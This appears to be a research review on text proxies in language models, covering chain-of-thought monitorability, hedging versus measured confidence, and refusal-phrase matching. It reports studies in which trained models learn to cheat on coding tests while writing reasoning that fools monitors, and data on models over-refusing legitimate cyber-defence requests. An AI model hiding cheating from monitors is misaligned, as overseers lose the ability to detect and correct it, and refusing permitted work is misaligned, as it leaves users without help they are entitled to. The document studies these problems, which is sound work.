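# When words stop tracking internal states: text proxies in language models under training pressure

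## Text proxies, internal states and optimization pressure

A text proxy is a feature of a language model's wording that people read as a sign of an internal state, such as the model's confidence or its plan to cheat on a test. Readers take "I'm not certain, but" as a sign of doubt, "I can't help with that" as a sign that the model recognised harm, and a page of orderly working as the reasoning that led to the answer. Researchers rely on these proxies because text is easy to read, while inferring a state from the billions of numbers inside a neural network is slow and often inconclusive. When training rewards or penalises the wording, a reliable proxy can become unreliable, and the change may not be detectable from the text alone.

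A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing writing. Many then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, each output earns a score called a reward, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When a program can't score the answers, people compare pairs of them, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model then scores outputs in place of people. Developers often add a KL penalty, which keeps the outputs statistically close to those of the model they started from. All of this is optimization pressure, and so is the simpler practice of generating many answers and keeping the one with the best score.

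Reasoning models also write a chain of thought (CoT), which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reward usually depends on the final output alone, so training shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to a high-scoring output. The reasoning is therefore worth reading, because it can contain things that training has pushed out of the answers, including a plain statement that the model is about to cheat. A monitor is a model or program that reads another model's text or actions and flags misbehaviour, and its recall is the share of actual misbehaviour that it flags. Using one frontier model to check another's actions and reasoning is now typical practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

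Decoupling is a decline in how well a text proxy predicts the internal state it stands for. To show that it has happened, researchers need to measure the text and the state independently of each other at two points in training.

### A reward on wording

When developers reward or penalise wording directly, the score usually has this form:

total reward = task reward + weight × text reward

A text reward meant to discourage something is negative. For example, a coding task might give a reward of 1 when the tests pass, with a penalty of 0.5 if the reasoning mentions cheating. An honest solution gets 1. Cheating gets 0.5 if the reasoning mentions it and 1 if it doesn't, because no term measures the cheating itself. The text reward is the same whether the internal state has changed or only the wording has. If honest attempts at a hard problem succeed one time in five, they average 0.2, while unmentioned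 cheating gets 1, so training pushes the model towards cheating without mentioning it.

Suppose a model cheats in 400 of 1,000 episodes and admits it in its reasoning in 380 of those. Honest episodes contain no admissions, and the monitor flags every admission, so its recall is 380 out of 400, or 95%. The developers then add a penalty for admissions, and after further training admissions fall to 38. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

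| | Episodes with cheating | Episodes with an admission | Recall | Cheating among episodes with no admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 400 | 380 | 95% | 20 of 620 (3%) |
| After, if the model cheats less | 40 | 38 | 95% | 2 of 962 (0.2%) |
| After, if the model cheats as before | 400 | 38 | 9.5% | 362 of 962 (38%) |

The same 38 admissions could appear with very different amounts of cheating. If cheating fell to 40 episodes, the penalty worked and the proxy is as good as it ever was. If it fell to 200, the penalty partly worked, but the proxy's recall is 19%. If it stayed at 400, the proxy broke, and an episode with clean reasoning now has a better than one-in-three chance of containing a cheat. Even a careful reader can't tell these cases apart from the reasoning text and needs a measure of cheating that does not depend on it.

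Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on basic Python problems. They showed the model two of the tests its code had to pass and hid a third. The task reward depended on the two visible tests, and a second reward was higher when a monitor reading the reasoning judged the solution genuine. Code that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden one counted as cheating, whatever the reasoning said. Cheating fell for roughly the first 400 training steps, then returned with reasoning that fooled the monitor. A developer who stopped checking the hidden test at step 400 would have recorded a success. The result is good evidence that this can happen, but weak evidence about how often it does, because the researchers had given the model a little practice at cheating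 beforehand so that it would explore the option.

A rise in flagged cheating is ambiguous too. In a later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned to hide its cheating in this way. It cheated 86.3% of the time, and the monitor's recall was 1.4%. They trained it to write reasoning that carried more information about the code to follow, and recall rose to 37.4%. They call the result revelation if the behaviour stays the same and the text now exposes it, and replacement if the behaviour changes along with the text. The training objective favours neither. Judging by the hidden test, the result here was mostly replacement, with cheating down to 26.6%. Multiplying the cheating rate by recall gives about 12 flagged cheats per 1,000 episodes before this training and about 100 after. The flag count alone would have made the model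 look much worse, even though actual cheating fell by more than two thirds.

Recall has a weakness of its own, since it depends on the monitor as well as on the text. Reasoning may omit the relevant fact, or contain it in a form that readers cannot follow, or state it clearly to a monitor that still gets the answer wrong. The earlier of the two papers puts a ceiling on what any monitor can achieve. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, and Y the property of interest, such as whether the model cheated. Let δ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. Then

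0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If that quantity is zero, a cleverer monitor is no help. If it is large, a given monitor may still miss what is there, so a drop in recall is a reason to try a better monitor before declaring the proxy broken.

### Goodhart's law

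The general principle dates back to at least 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in an article on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four ways this happens.

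The mildest is regressional. A proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. Pick the most assured-sounding of a hundred answers, and part of what you have picked is an answer that happened to come out boldly phrased. When goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected value of the goal G at a proxy score of m is

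E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

When the goal and the noise in the proxy have equal variances, on average half of a high score is noise. The goal still rises with the proxy, but more slowly, so if this were the only effect, optimizing the proxy harder would never reduce the goal.

Optimizing a language model against a proxy can lower the true score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which served as the true score, rose and then fell. When they sampled many answers and kept the best, the true score followed R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model (a measure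 of how far the outputs have moved) and α and β are constants fitted to the data. On that curve, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Adding a KL penalty during RL acted like stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. In their example, longer answers may always be better in the reward model's training data, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, and the language model ends up writing answers so long that more words add nothing.

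Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment on legal reasoning models in which the reward for surface features of the answers rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over training, while the reward for correctness stayed around zero.

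The adversarial variant involves another agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the metric. An example would be a model that works out what its monitor looks for and writes its reasoning to suit. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models. One version of the adversarial variant is the cobra effect, named after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's goal after the bounty as its old goal plus the regulator's metric, which is the reward formula above in different symbols. Not every case of hidden cheating implies a scheming model, because RL will favour silent cheating whenever silence scores better, whether or not the model has anything that could be called a plan. The four variants also often occur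 together, and one cannot tell from a falling correlation which of them is responsible.

The severity of the collapse depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large errors are less rare. For a text proxy, a long tail would mean that some outputs score extremely well for reasons unrelated to the internal state, and strong optimization is likely to find them.

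### Weak proxies, weakened proxies and unneeded text

A monitor that misses most cheating is compatible with three quite different histories, and people often report one as another.

The proxy may have been weak from the start. In the 1,000-episode example, recall would have been 9.5% before anyone added a penalty. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models from the same base, one on a correct reward and one on a flawed reward. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the flawed reward favoured exceeding it. A program labelled the cheating without using the models' reasoning. Models trained on flawed rewards cheated in 87% of episodes on average, against 5% for their counterparts. The monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating, although no reward applied to the reasoning. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was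 mostly about staying within the limit. Comparing the pairs shows that the flawed reward caused the cheating. The effect on the proxy is harder to classify than the title suggests, because monitorability was low throughout as cheating grew. The proxy looks more like one that never tracked this kind of cheating than one that training broke.

Training can only weaken a proxy that once worked. The Python experiment comes closer to meeting this condition, because monitor accuracy dropped as the model learned to get past the monitor. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2025 experiment with a penalty on incriminating reasoning in coding agents. Attributing the drop to the text reward requires a comparison with a model trained on the task reward alone. Anwar and colleagues ran that comparison. In two other environments, one with mathematics problems and one with formal theorem statements, the reasoning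 became misleading even without a reward on the text, and adding one made the problem worse. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tried to predict which rewards have this effect by classifying them by whether they conflict with the task reward.

Finally, a model may become able to act without producing the text. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. A model has to write down its intermediate steps when a task is too hard for it to hold them all internally, but it may also tend to write them down when it doesn't need to. As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing the steps down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by a team at OpenAI that included Pachocki, found that base models better at predicting text also reason better without a chain of thought. In the UK institute's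 tests, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had only managed problems that would take about 6.

None of this implies that recall has dropped. Anwar and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. The reasoning of a model like that could still reveal 95% of its cheats, as long as nothing in training rewards hiding them. Its recall would reflect a habit, and researchers could test whether it is only a habit by restricting the reasoning and seeing whether the model can still do the task.

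## Hedging words as a sign of uncertainty

A hedge such as "I think" or "probably" is a text proxy for a model's confidence in what it writes, and people act on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard trivia questions along with only the opening words of an AI system's answer. Participants chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt. They relied on answers with a plain opening, such as "The answer is", about as often as on those that expressed certainty, so a model that stops hedging sounds confident even if its confidence hasn't changed.

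### Estimating confidence without the hedges

To check whether hedges track confidence, researchers need an estimate of confidence that doesn't depend on them. One way to get it is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong and all unhedged. Each answer looks certain on its own, but their disagreement suggests the model was guessing.

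Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this idea into a score. For an answer that makes an assertion A, they drew 20 more answers to the same question and computed

confidence in A = 1 − (share of the other answers that contradict A)

Another language model, Gemini Ultra, judged which answers contradicted A. On 100 examples, its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. The method measures how consistent the model's answers are, whether or not they are true. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it 20 times and score as fully confident.

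Using token probabilities takes less compute. A model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and researchers can average the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. With reasoning models, the average tends to overstate confidence, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it out. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a 7-billion-parameter model tested on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs.

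They judged confidence estimates partly by expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. They also used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The token probabilities were a fair guide to which answers were more likely to be right (AUROC 0.72), but they were much too high overall (calibration error 0.36).

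Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activity to predict whether the answer is right. Damani and colleagues' probe had a calibration error of 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on six other datasets, so it worked well only on data similar to its training data.

Training can change these measures as well as the words. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports how well average token probability identified bad outputs, on a scale where 0 is chance. After fine-tuning, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.37 for English–Afrikaans outputs but stayed near 0 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A growing gap between a model's words and its measured confidence might therefore come from a change in the measure.

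### How well hedges match confidence

Yona and colleagues scored the wording by its decisiveness, meaning the probability that a reader would give to the assertion judging from the response alone. Gemini Ultra assigned these scores too, and they generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret phrases such as "highly likely". An answer's faithfulness is then

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

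averaged over the assertions in it. If a model gives the same answer only half the time but states it flatly, decisiveness is 1, confidence is 0.5 and faithfulness is 0.5. The score also drops when a model hedges something that it's sure of. To compare models fairly, the researchers gave each level of confidence equal weight, which means that a model that always answers decisively gets 0.5.

A study tested three Gemini models and two GPT models in early 2024 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things, and on Natural Questions, which consists of real users' queries. With an ordinary prompt, the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57 because the models didn't hedge at all. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised some scores. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA, and GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.63 when the prompt included worked examples.

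Even the 0.70 is lower than the score a model would get by attaching an even-odds hedge to every answer, regardless of its confidence. That model would score 0.75 if its confidence were spread evenly between 0 and 1, because its confidence would be 0.25 away from the middle on average. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is more informative, and it was weak even for the best combinations of model and prompt. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging.

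One could object that this holds models to human usage. A model might use "perhaps" in its own way, but consistently enough for a reader to learn what it means. Liu and Cohan tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026), using 11 datasets and 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told each model to hedge when uncertain. Then, for each hedge that a model used often enough, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences containing it, again estimating confidence from repeated samples.

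Within a dataset, each hedge matched a fairly stable level of confidence. The model's average confidence when it used a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with a mean error between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one dataset to another, the error was between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so someone who had learned what its hedges meant on one kind of question would misjudge its confidence on another by about 26 percentage points on average.

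For most of the models whose figures Liu and Cohan highlight, whether a sentence has a hedge is a more reliable sign of confidence than which hedge it has. They tested whether hedges keep the same order across datasets, so that if "probably" goes with more confidence than "perhaps" on one, it also does on the next. The rank correlation between datasets was 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13 models, but this counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. When they left it out, the correlation dropped from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it held up for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

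Differences in dataset difficulty explain some of the drift. The average confidence behind a hedge tended to be lower on datasets where the model was less accurate, so a model that writes "I think" throughout a hard dataset will seem to have changed the meaning of the phrase even if it hasn't. This explanation is of little help to a reader who doesn't know how hard the question is for the model.

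Hedges still give some information about whether an answer is right. Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time.

Yona and colleagues found a mismatch between hedges and confidence in finished models, as did Liu and Cohan. Neither group compared models before and after training, so the mismatch could have been there from the start. Liu and Cohan list the effect of different training procedures as a question for future work.

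### Preferences against doubt

There is good reason to suspect training, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model built on people's preferences. Zhou and colleagues examined four preference datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. People preferred plain statements to either, and disliked doubt more than certainty.

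These differences are small, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the reward model. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening phrase of a reply, such as "I think it's". The replies contained no answers, so the model could only have been scoring the wording. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86.

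They also compared models at successive stages of training, using the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Before RLHF, the models used words of doubt more often than words of certainty. After RLHF, they used words of certainty more often. The comparison shows that the wording changed, but it didn't measure confidence at each stage, so it can't rule out that the later models hedged less because they were more confident.

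Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied numerical confidence scores instead of hedging words. They made two copies of each answer and added a random score to each, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the answer.

They then trained Llama3-8B in several ways. The starting model had learned only by imitating example answers. Ordinary RLHF training included no requests for a confidence number. A second version added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so the same reward model also scored the number. The last two versions are fixes. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when the models answered directly.

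| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| RLHF that also scores stated confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| Retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| Adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF harms calibration, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and prompt. Much of that drop comes from better accuracy, which narrows the gap between the model's accuracy and its stated confidence, which is near certainty anyway.

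The damage is clearer when the reward model scored the stated number. The calibration error was 0.222, and a model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% on every question would have an error of 0.225. Before training, the number only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and training against this reward model removed most of that signal, with AUROC falling from 0.589 to 0.511.

For the first repair, the researchers retrained the reward model to reward high confidence on answers people had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. For the second, they kept the old reward model but removed the stated confidence before scoring, then added a bonus for high confidence when the answer scored above the recent average and a penalty when it scored below. The second repair reduced the calibration error to 0.046 but only returned AUROC to about its starting level. The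 model's stated confidence was now about right on average, but it still did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Calibration after post-training

The best-known comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), whose charts Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave to the options A to D matched how often those options were right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. A drop in ability probably doesn't explain the change, because OpenAI found that the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams it tested.

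In this result, reinforcement learning changed the token probabilities, which are one of the measures researchers use to check a model's words. The result involves no hedges or stated confidence, though people often cite it as evidence that training makes models sound overconfident. Stated confidence can even be better calibrated than token probabilities after such training, as in a 2023 study of RLHF models by Tian and colleagues, cited by Damani and colleagues.

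The pretraining loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text, helps explain the change. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model's probabilities are systematically too high or too low around a certain threshold, a simple rescaling would reduce the loss, so pretraining tends to remove the error. A reward for good answers applies no such correction. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different theory, which predicts calibration for models trained to predict text. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but doesn't rule it out.

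### Right-or-wrong grading

Models would be under pressure to hedge less even if nobody disliked hedging. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing still scores better on average when the chance is only 1%. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine used this scoring, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

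Their remedy is to announce a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, so the guess with a 30% chance is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and "I don't know" is the better reply. At a target of 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points.

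This incentive affects a model only if developers train or select models by such scores. They often do for reasoning models, because the usual reward for a maths problem is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B, an open model, was trained with that reward, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of its overconfidence on competition maths problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the neglect of calibration to the same habit of tracking only accuracy.

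Rewards aren't the only cause. The same paper cites a finding that models trained for conversation are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it, which suggests that the chat format contributes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews another proposal that optimizing for human preference leads a model to concentrate probability on one answer and neglect others that might be correct.

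None of these studies measures both ordinary hedges and sampled confidence through the same training run, so none shows that training decoupled them. Zhou and colleagues examined the wording at each stage but not the confidence, and the GPT-4 charts cover only probabilities. The evidence is better for stated numbers because Leng and colleagues compared them with correctness before and after training, though correctness is only a stand-in for the model's internal confidence.

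### Rewards that score stated confidence

Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and they added a term to the reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which statisticians have long used to grade weather forecasts and other predictions.

The model that is right 30% of the time now has a reason to admit it. If it states 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 when it's right and 0.81 when it's wrong, which averages 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. If it states 0.3, the average penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. No other number does better than 0.3. In general, if the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out to

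p² − (q − p)²

The second part is zero only when q equals p, so a model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The first part grows with p, so the model also does better by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The correctness term is necessary because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward removes this incentive, and that the incentive would return with some other scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score. Under that rule, a model that has a 0.3 chance of being correct and says so receives an average penalty of about 0.61, which is more than its average correctness reward of 0.3. It would score higher by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

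The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack facts it needed. One copy was rewarded for correctness alone, and another was trained with the combined reward. Both copies stated their confidence at test time.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error | AUROC |
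|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After the model was trained on correctness alone, its accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA added up to 100%, as they would if it claimed certainty every time. The error there fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because more of its answers were right. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the error rose. The combined reward almost eliminated the error on HotpotQA and halved it elsewhere. Unlike Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward, it also made the model's stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

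The model with the combined reward also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but this explained only a little of the improvement. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its HotpotQA calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The method's calibration error on unfamiliar questions is still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. The method may also reduce accuracy, which *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports as a problem with existing calibration methods. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the training tasks. On unfamiliar datasets, it rose after training on HotpotQA and fell slightly, from 52.5% to 50.9%, after training on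 maths.

Later work on small models supports the same conclusion. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) ranks rewards by how much overconfidence they should produce. Results for three models mostly followed the predicted order, and a reward based on the Brier score left a 3-billion-parameter model well calibrated. The exception was a model that often failed to format its answers properly. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

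This text reward works where the reward model's penalty on hedging failed because it compares the words with the outcome. The OpenAssistant reward model penalised "I think it's" whether or not the answer was good, while the Brier term penalises low confidence only to the extent that the answer turns out to be right. Under Google DeepMind's classification, the text reward doesn't conflict with the task reward.

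### From numbers to ordinary hedges

Most users never ask for a number, so it matters whether a model with calibrated numbers also hedges well in ordinary prose. Damani and colleagues tested only the numbers. Two of their results suggest that hedging might improve too. The training carried over to unfamiliar subjects, and the written analysis reduced the HotpotQA calibration error from 0.09 to 0.03, so the model could express something useful about its doubts in words. But the reward applied to a number in a marked field, and a model could learn to fill in that field correctly while still writing unhedged sentences everywhere else.

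In the four models for which Liu and Cohan give figures, a prompt meant to make hedging more faithful made the choice of hedge less informative about confidence. The prompt, which earlier work had found to improve hedging as people read it, tells a model that it has good access to its own uncertainty. With this prompt, the average confidence behind different hedges became more alike. For Llama3.1-8B, a measure of the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

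A model can hedge more without hedging better. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 model-written essays with 150 by people and found that the model-written ones had twice the density of what he calls performed hesitancy, phrases that sound uncertain without giving a source or a limit. He didn't measure the models' confidence, so the count can't show whether any of that hesitancy was warranted. The result does suggest that a model could easily satisfy a reward for hedging alone with empty phrases.

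A direct test would ask both copies of Qwen2.5-7B for answers in full sentences and, as Yona and colleagues did, compare how decisive each answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it across samples. If calibration in the numbers did not carry over to the prose, developers could score the prose itself. A judge model would estimate the probability each sentence conveys, and the Brier score would compare that estimate with the outcome. Damani and colleagues cite a similar method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, in which the reward depends on how confident a listener takes the speaker to be. The judge's estimate would then also be a proxy under training pressure, subject to Goodhart's law, and training could produce phrases that the judge scores as doubtful but people read as confident.

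## Refusal phrases as a sign of safety

People read a phrase such as "I can't help with that" as a sign that the model declined a request, recognised it as harmful, and wrote nothing dangerous in its reply. Any of these can be true without the others. A model may decline a harmless request, or apologise and then supply what the user asked for. Researchers have nevertheless counted refusal phrases to measure safety quickly, and developers have trained models to produce them.

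### How phrase matching works

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used a typical list of 12 phrases. Three are apologies such as "I'm sorry", three are self-descriptions such as "As an AI", and six express inability, such as "I cannot". A program looks for them anywhere in the reply, ignoring capital letters:

refusal score = 1 if the reply contains at least one of the phrases, otherwise 0

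This score ignores everything else in the reply, so the researchers added a second one, using a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content:

safety score = 1 if Llama Guard 2 labels the reply safe, otherwise 0

Suppose a user asks for a message to a bereaved colleague, and the model writes one that begins "I'm sorry for your loss". The refusal score is 1, which is a false alarm because the model did what the user asked.

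A reply can also be safe without containing a refusal phrase. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, a prompt asks for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. A modified version of Llama 3 70B replied that it was happy to help, but that no such evidence exists, and then explained how we know the Earth is round. The reply declined to make the case without using any of the listed phrases, so its refusal score is 0 and its safety score is 1. "I won't write that" would also get a refusal score of 0. The researchers also show a reply that contains a refusal phrase and then provides harmful content, which a phrase count alone would record as a successful refusal.

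### Agreement with human judges

How often phrase matching goes wrong depends on the models and the prompts. In *SCANS*, Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024) had three people judge replies from 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna to prompts from XSTest (250 harmless and 200 harmful) and OKTest (300 harmless prompts containing harmful-sounding words). Phrase matching gave refusal rates close to the judges'. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) checked some of their Llama and Gemma results by hand. Matching caught most refusals of harmless prompts but differed slightly from human labels on harmful ones, so they used a trained classifier for their main safety results.

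Phrase matching did worse in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). The study examined replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all 2024 models, to 2,390 requests from student teams defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a competition. Three of the researchers labelled 200 replies, and the phrase patterns agreed with their majority vote on 80% of them. The patterns flagged 50% of the replies as refusals, while the researchers flagged 35%. The 40 disagreements must therefore have been 35 false alarms and 5 misses, so about a third of the replies that the patterns flagged weren't refusals.

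The difference probably comes from how the models decline and what people ask them. Llama 2 and Vicuna tend to refuse in stock sentences, and most XSTest prompts are short questions that a model either answers or doesn't. Cao and colleagues also noticed that their method, which alters a model's internal activity, made refusals more formulaic and so easier to match. Security requests tend to get partial help with a warning attached. Campbell and colleagues' patterns counted warnings such as "potentially malicious" as refusals, but a helpful explanation of malware could easily contain one. The three human judges mostly agreed, so the replies weren't especially ambiguous.

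The researchers call their refusal rates upper bounds because of the extra false alarms, but that conclusion may not follow. The patterns flagged only 12.2% of replies in the full dataset, so the 200 replies they checked can't have been typical. If 35% of flagged replies throughout the dataset were false alarms and 5% of unflagged replies were missed refusals, there would be about 100 errors of each kind. The true refusal rate would still be about 12%, even though many individual labels would be wrong.

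### Refusals triggered by vocabulary

Even a correctly identified refusal is a poor sign that a prompt is harmful if harmless wording can trigger it. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B refused 58% of XSTest's harmless prompts. When asked how to kill the lights in a room, it replied that it couldn't explain how to harm living things, including the lights. The newer Llama 3 8B refused 13.6% of the harmless prompts.

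Every request in the cyber-defence dataset was legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest for requests to make systems more secure, at 43.8%, and zero for requests to analyse logs. Requests containing any of 11 words such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell" had a refusal rate of 30.5%, against 11.2% for the rest.

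Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the groups contain different requests. A question about an exploit may be harder to tell from an attack, whatever its wording. Replies to such questions are also more likely to contain the warnings that the patterns count as refusals. Both problems could exaggerate the effect of the vocabulary.

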